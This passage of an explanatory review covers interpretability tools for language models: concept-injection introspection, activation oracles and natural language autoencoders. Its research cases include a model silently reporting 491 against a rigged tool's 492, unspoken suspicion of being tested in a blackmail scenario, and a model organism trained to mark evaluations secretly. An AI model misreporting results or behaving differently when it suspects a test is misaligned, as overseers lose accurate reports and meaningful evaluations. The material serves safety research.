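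That error could have come from the limited choice of answers, so the researchers added a third option, that someone had manipulated the prompt. Llama then performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B had largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options, but it also failed with three.

Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, found the same kind of confusion with images. They showed Gemma 3 27B a plain grey image and injected a concept while it answered. In 34.7% of trials with an injection, the model correctly reported the concept as an injected thought, and it gave only three false alarms in 972 trials without one. But in 22.7% of trials with an injection, it reported seeing the concept in the image. Doubling the injection strength raised this rate to 51%.

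When the image showed an unrelated object, correct reports of the injected thought fell to 2.7%. With a reworded prompt and no injection, the model reported an injected thought for 93% of images, such as "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog. It had presumably made these associations itself but misreported where they came from.

Zou and colleagues reply to Singh and colleagues that detecting an anomaly can be a form of introspection if the report meets Lindsey's criteria. A general bias towards answering "yes" is unlikely to explain their results, since the models had to pick one position out of ten. Neither random vectors of the same size nor writing the concept word into the text at that position produced correct answers, so the models were responding to something more specific than the size of the disturbance or an odd word. But a mechanism that points to the position with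 the most out-of-place concept could pass this test without representing anything about the model's own thoughts, so the second condition remains unmet.

The gaslight result counts most against the claim that models recognise injections as injections. The added line presumably changes the activations too, so a model that reports an intrusive thought about bread may be right about its state but wrong about the cause. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its own states without knowing where they came from. Nisbett and Wilson made a similar distinction for people, who can often say what they are thinking about but not what led them to think it.

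Someone who asks why a model answered "Saturn" wants to know the cause. A model might detect that "Saturn" was unusually prominent in its activations but be unable to tell whether the user's remark, the flattening argument or an injection had made it so. It might not even detect the prominence if the cause was the user's remark, because a remark is ordinary input and contains nothing out of place. Lindsey also warns that models never encounter injections in training, and that it is unclear how far the results carry over to more natural conditions.

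## Translating activations into sentences

Researchers can pass a model's activations to a second model trained to describe them in sentences, which avoids relying on the first model's account of its own state. These descriptions may include something nobody had thought to look for, whereas a probe like those used to predict answers only gives a score for one question chosen in advance.

### Activation oracles

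An *activation oracle* is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made each oracle by fine-tuning a copy of the model they wanted to examine. The oracle's prompt contains a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and some placeholder tokens. At an early layer, the researchers take the oracle's own activation $h$ at each placeholder and add a recorded activation $v$, rescaled to the same length:

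$$h' = h + \|h\| \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The oracle then answers in ordinary text. It learned from about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about instructions the examined model had received, such as to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the recorded activations.

An oracle could do well on such tasks by working out what the text said. To test whether oracles can do more, Karvonen and colleagues used 20 models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The word was not in the prompts either, but the oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. In another test, models learned facts about 100 fictional people, and the oracle had to state those facts using activations recorded on a sentence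 containing only a person's name. Oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, up from 5% without training. Oracles can evidently read some information that is not in the text, but most of their answers on these two tests were wrong.

### Confident answers and blind spots

A wrong answer does less harm if it comes with a warning. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, looked for such a warning in four oracles, using 6,000 secret-word questions for each. They asked each oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They also repeated each question 20 times and measured how often the most common answer came up. The last two columns of the table give the probability that a random correct answer received a higher confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

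| Model examined | Correct in free text | Correct from a list of 20 words | Stated confidence | Agreement over 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 |

The oracle for Gemma-2-9B almost always rated its confidence at 100. Agreement between repeated answers was much more informative, although an oracle can repeat the same mistake.

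Almost all the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 candidate words. The oracles often wrote something generic, such as "secret" or "password". They did much better when they had to choose from the list, so they had more information than their free answers showed. But an auditor looking for an unknown motive has no such list to give them.

Extra training can make an oracle worse at finding what it is supposed to find. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on activations from models with a secret word. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the ordinary model named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on models hiding a different word did so 71% of the time, and those trained on a model hiding the same word only 35%. The effect was smaller when the examined models had learned to refuse questions about their secret.

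When one model hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a "leaf" model tended to miss "leaf" and find "moon", and an oracle trained on a "moon" model did the reverse. Yet a probe could identify the missing word from the oracle's own activations far more often than chance, so the information had reached the oracle but was left out of its answer. One plausible reason is that the word influenced all the training activations but the training questions didn't ask about it, so the oracle learned to treat it as background. When an oracle omits something, the information may therefore have been absent or present but unreported, and the same is true of a reasoning trace.

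### Natural language autoencoders

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, and for many internal states nobody knows the answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by judging a description on whether another model can rebuild the activation from it. A *natural language autoencoder* consists of two modified copies of the model under study, and works as follows:

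1. The researchers record an activation $h$ at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model.
2. The first copy, the *verbaliser*, receives $h$ in place of a word in a fixed prompt. It writes a description $z$, usually four or five short passages.
3. The second copy, the *reconstructor*, reads only $z$ and produces an estimate of the activation, $\hat{h}$.
4. The researchers compare $\hat{h}$ with $h$, and training adjusts both copies to reduce the average squared error:

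$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|h - \hat{h}\|^2\right]$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to write descriptions that lead to small reconstruction errors.

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, because a model doesn't normally receive a middle-layer activation as though it were a word. The researchers therefore began with supervised training. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 passages of text and asked it to list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learned to produce these lists from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the lists. Claude saw only the text, so its lists were informed guesses about what the activations contained.

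The reconstruction error can be low even when the descriptions are not readable English. In some early runs without the supervised start, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The later versions also include a KL-divergence penalty that grows as the verbaliser's word choices move away from what it learned in the supervised stage. This penalty helps keep the text readable, but it does not reward the verbaliser for accurate descriptions.

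The usual measure of success is the *fraction of variance explained*, where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\|h - \hat{h}\|^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\|h - \bar{h}\|^2\right]}$$

A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The supervised stage reached 0.3 to 0.4, and full training reached 0.6 to 0.8. A score of 0.7 means that the squared error is 30% of what guessing the average would produce, not that 70% of the description is true.

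### Changing a rhyme by editing a description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the descriptions already mentioned "rabbit". To test whether this was a plan, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in a description. They passed both versions through the reconstructor, $R$, and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break:

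$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z_{\text{original}}), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha \|h\| \frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

When $\alpha$ was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house" instead. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

This is direct evidence that the activation at the line break can influence the rhyme. It is weaker evidence of a plan, because the edited text contained the word "mouse" and the change may have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt implied that even numbers would earn a reward, the user asked for an odd number, and the model usually gave an even one. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the descriptions and applied the difference in the same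 way, the model gave odd numbers much more often. A change in a random direction had less effect.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld are more cautious. The edit may have acted like a new instruction that even numbers are penalised. If so, it shows little about whether the original state was a belief about rewards. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the model's public interface.

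### The answer that ignored a tool

In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool, then returned to that stored answer. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, the kind of map that had shown how a model added 36 and 59. The graph showed features for a number ending in 91 while the model was still reading the problem. When the model wrote its final answer, these features outweighed the one for the tool's 92.

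The descriptions also referred to deception, but only where the model gave the misreported result. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. The graph supports the account of where 491 came from, but it does not test whether the model registered that it was misleading the user, which is what a safety auditor would most want to know.

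### Unspoken suspicion of a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better because of it. Developers usually look for signs of this recognition in the trace, but a model can recognise a test without saying so. In one test, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer and declined, without mentioning any suspicion. A description of its activations read, "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

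The researchers measured how common this was by describing the activations at 50 random points in each response. They counted a response as showing evaluation awareness if at least one description did. Anthropic reports that, by this measure, the model showed signs of awareness on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks, and in under 1% of real conversations on claude.ai. The figure was 16% on a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, although its written output never expressed any suspicion.

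False alarms are a concern because one description out of 50 is enough to flag a response. If each description had an independent 0.6% chance of being a false alarm, about 26% of responses would be flagged by accident. The low figure for real conversations makes that unlikely. So does a sample of 50 internal coding sessions, in which only two were flagged, both about designing evaluations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no record of what the model believed, so they tried to change its beliefs. When they adjusted the activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested, the measured awareness of being tested rose or fell as expected. They also rewrote prompts from 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all of them, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

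These checks show that the descriptions respond to something that differs between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld point out that this could be a belief about being tested, or a representation of artificial wording or a familiar benchmark format. The 26% is therefore better for comparing sets of prompts than for estimating how often the model believes it is in a test.

The method also misses awareness that is explicit in the model's responses. In the blackmail test, the responses expressed suspicion more often than the descriptions did, partly because the descriptions were taken at only 50 points, which cover little of a long response. But even descriptions taken right next to the stated suspicion did not mention it.

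### Invented details

The descriptions often contain incorrect details. One from the rhyme experiment included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Another, from a passage on Korean historical records, named a source that the passage did not mention. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check such claims against the text, broad themes were right more often than names or quotations. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true, so the researchers look for repeated themes. Repetition is only a rough guide because neighbouring activations may be similar enough to produce the same mistake.

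The share of false claims in the descriptions stayed roughly constant during training, even as reconstruction improved. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced this share by rewarding true claims and penalizing false ones in a short final stage. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The reward also covers only claims that someone can check against the text, which excludes claims about why the model did something.

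### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld object to the reconstruction test itself because it has no separate way to penalise a false explanation. Suppose an activation from the planet question produces the description "a quiz about planets, with Saturn suggested by the user; the model is deferring to the user". The first part helps to identify the activation, but the reconstructor may work just as well without the second, which explains what the activation does. Replacing the second part with the false explanation "the model is ignoring the user and relying on physics" would lower the score only if it moved the reconstruction further from the original activation, since that distance is all the score measures.

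Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, gives a proof of a related point. Let $V$ be the verbaliser, and let $\sigma$ be a rule that consistently exchanges one text for another, for example by swapping "Saturn" and "Jupiter". If the reconstructor reverses the swap before reading, then

$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ V) = R \circ V$$

The reconstruction is identical, but the description would mislead a reader. No reconstruction score can rule this out. In practice, the supervised start and the penalty make such a code less likely, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly. Descriptions can also be false without being in code. Denamganaï cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner in which an autoencoder that started from implausible descriptions explained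 0.68 of the variance, against 0.70 for a standard one. Evaluators judged 0.7% of the first autoencoder's claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard one.

Denamganaï also tested how much a reader can learn from the descriptions, using just under 100 real conversations with each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote one true account and eight versions with one or two details changed, and another model tried to pick out the true one. On a scale where 0 means no better than with unrelated evidence and 100 means perfect, the second model scored 12 for Qwen and about 25 for Gemma when it read the descriptions, compared with 92 to 100 when it read the transcript. For Qwen, readers scored between 58 and 74 on the easier task of telling which conversation an account came from.

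That is close to what Šekrst and Geld would predict. Their argument shows that support for an explanation has to come from something other than the reconstruction score. It does not show that most explanations are false, and the rhyme and tool cases do have such independent support. They suggest separating the two parts of each description and editing the explanatory part, as in the rhyme experiment, to see whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. For a hidden goal or an unspoken suspicion, however, a predicted change may fit several explanations equally well.

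### A model trained to mark evaluations

Tools for detecting unspoken awareness would be easier to judge if researchers knew when a model was aware. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) built a model for this purpose from Qwen3.5-27B. They trained it on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it on traces edited to leave out any discussion of evaluations or the symbol.

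The symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU questions and 14.8% of answers to prompts from real users. With a system prompt stating that the conversation was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every set tested. After the training, the model still wrote about recognising a test question in up to 20% of traces on some benchmarks.

The researchers tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. They used ten probes, activation oracles and the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words an activation is likely to lead to. They built these tools on the original model, so the tools could not have learned what the symbol meant. The table gives the probability that a tool scored a random response with the symbol higher than a random response without it. It shows the best version of each tool, using activations taken just before the trace began.

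| Prompts | Probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real user conversations | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning benchmark (BBH) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

No tool was reliable across all four sets, and these figures probably overstate their performance because the researchers picked the best of many versions. However, the symbol is an imperfect label. It appeared in only 5% of responses to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and mostly followed exam-like formatting, so a tool that looks for suspicion about a user's motives could miss it. The model may also have recognised some evaluations only after it began reasoning, although the tools did not do consistently better at later points.

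Donnelly and colleagues did not test natural language autoencoders, so their results don't directly challenge the 26% figure. But the results are a good reason to test autoencoders on a model like this one before relying on them to detect unspoken awareness.

### What a translation adds to a probe

The main advantage of these descriptions over a probe is that researchers don't have to know in advance what to look for. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions kept referring to Russian well before the reply, as if the model had concluded that the user's first language was Russian. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

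In a more controlled test, an AI auditor had to find the hidden motive behind a model's strange habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. According to Anthropic, when the auditor had no access to the training data, it succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools. Because an autoencoder uses hundreds of tokens for each description, researchers usually have to choose which parts of a long trace to examine.

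A probe can do better than these descriptions when the question is known. Denamganaï planted hints in multiple-choice questions and found that a linear probe could detect from the activations whether a hint had caused the answer, but the autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B and found that the descriptions became no more useful after the first fifth of training. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's result suggests that activations contain at least some of this information and that the descriptions omit it.

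A translator therefore produces another report, with its own omissions and inventions. A dream decoder scores only the categories its designers chose, so its limits are fairly easy to see, but a fluent paragraph doesn't show what it leaves out. If a translator's description of the planet question mentioned that the user favored Saturn, that would be a good reason to repeat the question without the user's remark, but it couldn't replace that test.
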